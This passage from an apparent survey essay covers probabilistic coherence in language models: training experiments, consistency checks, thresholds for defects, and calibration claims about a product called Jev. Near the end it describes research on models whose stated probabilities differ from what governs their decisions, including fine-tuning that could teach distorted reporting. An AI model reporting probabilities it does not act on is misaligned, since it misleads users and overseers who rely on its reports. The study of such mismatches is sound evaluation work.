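*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) was an early demonstration that training can improve coherence without a bettor or outside information. The researchers trained small models from scratch on an artificial language in which each sentence states that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. Fifteen simulated authors wrote each collection of texts. Each author was consistent, but they disagreed with one another about parts of the order. To find a model's credence in "a comes before b", the researchers hid the middle word and read the probability the model gave to "before".

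After this first stage of training, the models' credences in a sentence and its negation already added up to about 1, as one would expect from models that average consistent authors. But the models violated other requirements, such as transitivity. In more than 15 percent of the transitivity tests, some models gave "a comes before c" too low a credence given their credences in "a comes before b" and "b comes before c".

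Betz and Richardson then had each model write texts starting from its strongest beliefs and train on those texts, mixed with some of the original sentences. Over 300 rounds, coherence improved on most measures. The researchers later taught the models a fact that contradicted the original texts. Models that kept training on their own writing adopted the fact and stayed about as coherent as before. Without this self-training, one method of teaching the fact left the models with incoherent beliefs, and another left them with credences that carried almost no information.

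This experiment is more favorable to the excuse of limited computation than Dragonevskiy's is. The text the models wrote contained little new information, so much of the improvement probably came from working out the consequences of their existing beliefs, which takes computation. The experiment can't show whether coherence reduced accuracy, because the artificial language describes no real order for the beliefs to match.

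In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also trained models on their own answers, but to make the models' credences stable over time. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one session and recorded the probability of each option before every answer. A model's own answers give it no new evidence, so its probabilities should not change in a predictable direction. A logical inductor's probabilities behave in much the same way in the long run. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

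Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and OLMo-3-7B so that their early probabilities matched their later ones. The drift between the two fell substantially on three tests, although the training questions came only from the common-sense test. The results for Llama below compare the original model, asked each question once, with the fine-tuned model, which also saw one or five "seed" answers it had already given to the same question in separate sessions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

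| | General knowledge | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy, fine-tuned with five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Calibration error, original | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Calibration error, fine-tuned with one seed | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Calibration error, fine-tuned with five seeds | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Calibration improved on all three tests with five seeds, but with one seed it got worse on two of them. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that reducing drift doesn't ensure good calibration. It doesn't ensure informative answers either. A model has no drift if it always assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four options, or if it picks its first answer at random and then always repeats it. The training also covers only one question at a time, so it doesn't test whether answers to related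 questions are consistent with each other.

### Coherence as a by-product of accuracy

The accuracy theorem implies that a model with the best possible expected Brier score would be coherent, so in theory developers shouldn't need to target coherence. But coherence improves the score only slightly. Correcting credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in a claim and its negation improves it by 0.005, and a model can usually gain far more by learning facts.

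In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site. On the news questions, the model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. A right answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² plus a bonus of 1, and a wrong answer earned −q². The reward did not compare answers with one another.

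When the reward included only the bonus for right answers, the model's stated probabilities became so poor that always stating zero would have scored better. When it included only the squared score, about 40 percent of the time the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence, a safe but uninformative strategy much like giving 0.5 to everything. With both parts, this happened about 4 percent of the time. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its real probability.

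The trained model was more coherent on most of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues had designed, which use the logarithmic measure of incoherence:

| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Two claims and their conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Two wordings of a claim | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
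| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Chandak and colleagues give the overall improvement as 44 percent in one place and 15 percent in another, and the averages for the ten checks support the lower figure. The inconsistency score for negation rose by almost half. A similar increase, from 0.043 to 0.063, would result from changing credences of 0.50 and 0.70 in a claim and its negation to 0.50 and 0.74. Negation may have got worse because most of the training questions asked for a name or a place, so the model had little practice estimating how likely a claim was to be false. The model also reasons in writing before it answers, and training may have changed how long it reasons, so the result is not a clean test of what a model can do with a fixed amount of computation.

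Models also learn to reason from limited evidence better from an ideal Bayesian reasoner's answers than from true answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied models that recommend one of three flights and then see which one the user prefers, over five rounds. One copy was trained on the users' actual choices and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The first agreed with the ideal reasoner 69 percent of the time and the second 84 percent. After one or two rounds, even an ideal reasoner can't know the user's preferences, so the user's actual choice is often not the one that the evidence supports. A model trained to match that choice therefore learns from many answers that it had no good reason to give.

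This method requires researchers to compute an ideal reasoner's answers for the model to imitate. They can do this for flights with four features, but not for most political or economic forecasts. Matching those answers is also only indirect evidence of coherence, since a model can recommend the right flight from incoherent credences.

### Relations that the trainers already knew

The models in these training experiments had at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Dragonevskiy penalized only first-token probabilities and did not check whether the numbers in the model's written answers also became coherent. None of the experiments trained a model on the stock questions of Andrews and Sarkar, so it is unknown how much training could reduce the incoherence on those questions.

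A Dutch book penalty also requires someone to know how the claims are related. Dragonevskiy partly relaxed this requirement by replacing the fixed bets with a small neural network that learned where to bet. The network chose among eight unlabeled bets, four on genuine pairs and four on decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. By the end of training, it placed about 75 percent of its stakes on the genuine pairs, up from 50 percent, and the language model became about as coherent as with the fixed bets. But the network had access to clues such as negation words and the overlap between sentences, so it could find the genuine pairs without any logical reasoning.

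The logical relations in these experiments are simple, such as negation, rewording and order. None of the experiments includes claims whose logical relations take a lot of work to discover, which is where limited reasoners have the best excuse for incoherence.

A developer could create such claims by multiplying two large primes and asking for the last digit of the smaller one. The developer would already know the answer, but the model would have to work it out. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and full coherence requires a credence of 1 in the correct digit. Training might achieve that for short numbers. For long ones, a well-trained model would presumably settle on about 0.25 for each digit, which adds up to 1 but is still not fully coherent. If more computation per answer changed those credences and more training didn't, limited computation would be a good explanation for the remaining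 incoherence.

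## When incoherence should count as a defect in a model

Anyone who tests a model for coherence has to decide how much incoherence to tolerate. Paleka and colleagues fail a model on a consistency check when their logarithmic measure of incoherence reaches 0.01. Credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation would score about that much. They compare this threshold to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a total probability of 110 percent of winning a US presidential election.

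The threshold is a convention, since Paleka and colleagues write that they had to pick one and probability theory doesn't favor 0.01 over 0.005 or 0.02. The choice can matter a great deal. Andrews and Sarkar set no threshold for arbitrage profit, but in their results for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6.

A fixed threshold on the logarithmic scale also allows larger gaps when credences are near 50 percent than when they are near 0 or 100 percent. Credences of 0.53 in a claim and 0.53 in its negation add up to 106 percent, but they score 0.004 and pass. Credences of 0.99 and 0.04 add up to only 103 percent but score just over 0.01 and fail.

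### Rounding and repeated calls

Some incoherence comes from rounding. If a model rounds to whole percentages, the sum of its credences in a claim and its negation can differ from 1 by up to 0.01. Some models round more coarsely. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to state probabilities, its 960 answers included only eight different values, and 70 percent of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 can by itself make the sum differ from 1 by 0.05.

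Answers also vary between identical requests. Paleka and colleagues would not discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next. Li and colleagues measured this kind of noise in Jev by asking every question twice. In each run, they added the probabilities of each statement and its negation, which should total 1. They then divided the difference between the two runs' totals by √2, because the difference between two noisy totals varies √2 times as much as one total does. The average result was 0.013, which is roughly how far from 1 a coherent model's totals would be, on average, if it had Jev's noise. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average.

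A tester can use the noise floor to identify gaps that are too small to interpret, but not to decide which gaps are acceptable. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit of 0.002 is about 40 times what rounding could produce, yet few users would notice it. If a model's forecasts jumped between 30 and 50 percent on identical requests, its noise floor would be high, and the noise itself would be a defect.

### What a conflict between answers proves

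Incoherent answers can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing models this way in *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that Donald Trump will win an election and 0.7 that someone else will. The correct probabilities must add up to 1, so a tester can tell before the election that at least one of the answers is off by at least 0.1.

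Checking a model's answers for consistency is most useful where people can't tell whether its answers are correct. For example, a chess program should rate a position the same way after the two colors swap places, and a weak player can check this without understanding the position. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on forecasting questions that resolve by 2028.

A conflict between answers doesn't show which one is wrong, however. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that this is true for any question whose answer logic leaves open. No matter how badly the model's answers to that question conflict with its answers to related questions, some pattern of outcomes would make its answers to that question perfectly calibrated and put all the error in its answers to the related ones.

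Incoherence doesn't even prove that any of the answers are miscalibrated. Kato's counterexample has two kinds of case, each making up half of the total:

| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in A | 1 | 0 |
| Credence in not-A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The model is always right about A. It always gives not-A a credence of 0.5, and not-A is true half the time, so both sets of answers are calibrated. Yet every pair is badly incoherent, with an arbitrage profit of 0.25. The model could have given a much better credence in not-A by subtracting its credence in A from 1, but a check of calibration alone would not reveal this.

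Coherent answers can also be miscalibrated. A model that always assigns 0.9 to heads and 0.1 to tails is coherent, but if the coins are fair, it is badly miscalibrated. Kato points out that no consistency check can detect this kind of error.

Averages are more informative than single pairs. If a model is calibrated on two questions, its average credence in each equals how often the answer is yes, and those frequencies must be coherent. In the counterexample, the sums of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1, but Jev's totals for three labels average 1.14. Its probability for a label was therefore too high by 0.047 on average, whichever labels were right.

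Testers can easily claim a larger calibration error than such data support. Kato adds two more kinds of case to the counterexample and makes all four kinds equally common. In one of the new kinds, the model gives A a credence of 0 and not-A a credence of 0.75. In the other, it gives A 1 and not-A 0.25. Making every pair coherent would require moving the answers by 3/16 on average. But the model could still be right about A every time. Not-A would then always be true when its credence was 0.75 and always false when its credence was 0.25. The calibration error would be 0.25 on half of the answers about not-A, or 1/16 averaged over both questions. A tester who reported a calibration error of 3/16 would be claiming three times what the answers prove.

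Rounding can hide an error as well as create one. Suppose that in the original counterexample the credence in not-A is 0.501 when the credence in A is 1, and 0.499 when the credence in A is 0. Each value now occurs with only one credence in A, so if the model is right about A, not-A is always true when its credence is 0.499 and never true when it is 0.501. Kato shows that no pattern of outcomes makes the model calibrated on both questions, and that its average calibration error across the two must be at least 0.25, but the proof fails if both numbers are rounded to 0.50.

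Paleka and colleagues measured how well consistency predicts accuracy across forecasting models and found that it depended on the consistency check and the set of questions. On questions from forecasting sites, inconsistency on a check involving conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasts. The correlation for negation was 0.60. On questions written from news articles, the correlation for negation was −0.36, so models that handled negation more consistently tended to be somewhat less accurate.

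### Three cases of different sizes

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.53 to both a claim and its negation, so that they add up to 1.06. Another assigns 0.7 to a provable mathematical claim that nobody has proved yet. A third puts the chance that a stock will rise at 0.30, but raises it to 0.36 when the user mentions that their phone battery is at 70 percent.

| | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic measure (0.01 fails) |
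|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation add up to 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 in an unproved theorem | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Forecast moves from 0.30 to 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

If the tester counts only worlds where the theorem is true, the mathematical answer is ten times as incoherent as the others by the first measure, and it is the only one that fails by Paleka and colleagues' threshold. Yet it is also the only one of the three that looks reasonable, so a tester needs a criterion besides the size of the incoherence to decide what counts as a defect.

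### Six possible tests

The least controversial requirement is that measured incoherence should exceed the noise. Otherwise, a tester may mistake rounding effects for incoherence in the model's beliefs. But incoherence that exceeds the noise can still be trivial or excusable, so meeting this requirement is not enough to make it a defect.

Limited reasoners have an excuse for incoherence when the logical relation takes a lot of work to discover, which suggests counting incoherence as a defect only when the relation is easy to see. This fits ordinary judgments about people, but the line is hard to draw because difficult proofs consist of easy steps. Dragonevskiy proves a bound on how small errors add up along a chain of reasoning. Suppose each step of a proof follows from the one before, and a model's credence never drops by more than 0.001 from one step to the next, which is too little for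 anyone to notice. Over 300 steps, its credence can still fall from 1 in the axioms to 0.7 in the conclusion.

Another option is to count a conflict as a defect only if it persists both when the model answers the questions together and when it reasons for longer. Such a conflict is hard to blame on missing information or lack of time. If more reasoning removes a conflict, limited computation was probably the cause, which partly excuses it. But if asking the questions together removes the conflict without extra computation, limited computation was not the cause, and people who ask in separate sessions will still get conflicting answers. This test can't be applied to some products. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile of TypeSafe and its chief executive, Jev evaluates each question in a request independently, so asking them together gives it no new information.

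An engineer might call an inconsistency a defect if someone could remove it without making the model less accurate. Dragonevskiy's training experiments show that this is sometimes possible, and it seems fair to expect developers to fix what they easily can. The test's weakness is that its result depends on what people have tried so far. A repair can also be too narrow. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts its answers to fit together. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or the accuracy of its forecasts.

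Users care mostly about whether a conflict leads to a bad decision. Kato describes software that sends a customer's message to billing when the probability of a refund request exceeds a threshold, and to general support when the probability of any other request exceeds it. In Li and colleagues' tests, Jev gave both a statement and its negation more than 0.5 in 31 of 480 pairs. At that rate, software with a threshold of 0.5 would send about one message in 15 to both departments. The objection to judging incoherence by its effect on decisions is that developers usually don't know their users' thresholds. Credences of 0.90 in a statement and 0.16 in its negation do no harm at a threshold of 0.5, but they matter to someone who acts on any risk above 15 percent. Coherent answers can also do just as much harm if they are wrong.

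Finally, one could count incoherence as a defect only when it exceeds the human rate. People are often the alternative to a model as a source of advice, and they are incoherent too. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four older models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events and found the same pattern of errors that psychologists find in people. For example, the probability of A plus the probability of "B but not A" should equal the probability of "A or B", but people and models both tend to make the sum too high.

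Zhu and Griffiths favor an explanation in which a reasoner imagines a few cases and combines them with a prior assumption that pulls every answer toward 0.5. Suppose the underlying probabilities are coherent, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the reasoner imagines ten cases and the prior counts as two more, one where the event happens and one where it doesn't, the average answers are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50. The first two add up to 0.58 instead of 0.50. Imagining more cases would shrink the error, so on this account limited computation causes some human incoherence.

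Under this explanation, the probabilities of a claim and its negation still add up to 1 on average, because the prior pulls both toward 0.5 by equal amounts. A consistent total of 1.06 would therefore be worse than the human pattern. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for claims and their negations were almost perfectly coherent.

The human rate of incoherence is useful for deciding whether to consult a person or a model, but it is a poor standard for what counts as a defect. People make mistakes in long division, but a calculator that makes the same mistakes is still defective. A popular model also repeats the same bias for all its users, whereas different people's errors partly cancel out.

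### How the three cases fare

| | Sum of 1.06 | 0.7 in an unproved theorem | Shift after the battery remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds noise | If it recurs | Yes | If it recurs |
| Relation is easy to see | Yes | No | Yes |
| Survives joint questions or more reasoning | Depends on the model | Until the model finds a proof | Unknown |
| Removable without loss of accuracy | Yes | No | Probably |
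| Harms a decision | Near a threshold | Not in a way anyone could avoid | Near a threshold |
| Exceeds the human rate | Probably | No | Probably not |

A single total of 1.06 could be an accident, although probably not with Jev. A miss of 0.06 is more than three standard deviations, which would be rare if Jev's noise follows a bell curve. If the total keeps coming out at 1.06, it is a small but real defect. An operator can detect it by adding the two probabilities, and can remove the conflict by asking only about the claim and subtracting the answer from 1 to get the probability of its negation.

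The credence of 0.7 in the theorem is not a defect. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to many conjectures that look equally plausible, and 70 percent of them are true. Its average Brier score is 0.21. If it gave them all a credence of 1, it would be coherent about the true ones, but the false ones would worsen its average score to 0.30. It would be a defect if the model also gave the theorem's negation 0.4, or if it stayed at 0.7 when given a short, checked proof.

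The battery remark causes a conflict no larger than the first, but it is more worrying because a user who mentions a phone battery has no reason to suspect that the forecast has moved. When a user asks about both a claim and its negation, they can see that the answers don't add up. Someone who wants a higher forecast can also get one by mentioning a higher number. Irrelevant numbers sway people too, an effect psychologists call anchoring, so the model's incoherence here would probably be excused if it were judged against the human rate.

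Andrews and Sarkar's measurements could miss a shift like this one. They found that the remark about the battery made answers significantly less coherent, but they compared only answers that followed the same remark. If the remark moved one forecast from 0.30 to 0.36 and its complement from 0.70 to 0.64, the two would still add up to 1. To detect the shift, a tester would also have to compare these forecasts with answers to the same questions without the remark. Somebody would also have to judge which remarks are irrelevant, since, as Andrews and Sarkar concede, a user's optimism about a stock might have some basis.

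In these cases, whether incoherence counts as a defect depends mostly on whether the relation is easy to see and whether someone could have avoided the conflict with little effort. The possible harm is a better guide to which defects a developer should fix first.

### Honesty, competence and the interface

Incoherence alone doesn't show dishonesty, although a person who told one customer 0.30 and another 0.36 might be lying to one of them. A dishonest report has to differ from what the speaker believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a reasoner that holds inaccurate beliefs in good faith from a model whose stated probabilities don't reflect what governs its decisions. Fine-tuning could produce the second kind, for example by teaching a model to state distorted probabilities.

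Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's stated probabilities reflect the information it uses in decisions. They ask for a probability in one session and a decision about the same case in another. Suppose the model states a 0.30 probability of disease for each of 200 patients and recommends treatment for half of them. If 40 percent of the patients it would treat have the disease, but only 20 percent of the others do, its decisions used information that the stated probability left out. The researchers also check whether the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. Neither check requires assuming a particular utility function for the model.

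On diagnosis tasks in four medical settings, the models' decisions contained extra information, but only a little for the strongest models. The test can't prove that a report is sincere. Yamin and colleagues note that a model that states random probabilities and makes random decisions would pass the first check.

A tester could adapt this method to the battery remark by collecting the model's forecasts and decisions both with and without the remark. If only the forecasts change, the fault is in how the model reports its probabilities. If the decisions change too, the remark has affected the model's judgment, which is a failure of competence. A reporting fault would be lying only if the model's training or instructions rewarded the false number.

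If a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.06 only when it is asked for them in separate sessions, the fault is more likely in the interface than in the model, because the model doesn't have access to one answer while giving the other. Requiring a single number may also contribute. Dragonevskiy suggests letting models state a range instead. A set of ranges avoids a sure loss as long as some coherent credences fit inside them. A model that gave both the claim and its negation a range of 0.50 to 0.56 would pass this test, since 0.50 and 0.50 add up to 1. But a model could always pass by answering "between 0 and 1", so a tester would also have to reward narrow ranges.

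### What a developer promises by calling a model calibrated

TypeSafe's stated goal for Jev, as AI Engineer reports it, is that answers with a probability of 80 percent should be right about 80 percent of the time. Kato notes that TypeSafe's documentation called Jev calibrated but also advised users not to expect answers to separate questions to obey arithmetic identities. It included an example in which a question and its negation added up to 1.19. (A later revision removed the examples.)

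Kato's counterexample shows that the two statements are compatible. Calibration describes many answers taken together, so any single pair can still conflict. TypeSafe did not promise that customers can add, subtract or compare its probabilities across differently worded questions, though a customer who hears "calibrated" might assume so.

The promise TypeSafe did make can be tested even without knowing the right answers. Kato asked Jev for 12 related probabilities about each of 10,000 news articles and calculated from the answers that the calibration error, averaged over the 12 probabilities, was at least 0.029. That rules out perfect calibration on these questions, though perhaps not "about 80 percent".

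The same reasoning applies when a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.06. A single such pair is compatible with perfect calibration. But if the total averages 1.06 over many pairs, the model's calibration error must be at least 0.03 on the claims, the negations, or both.
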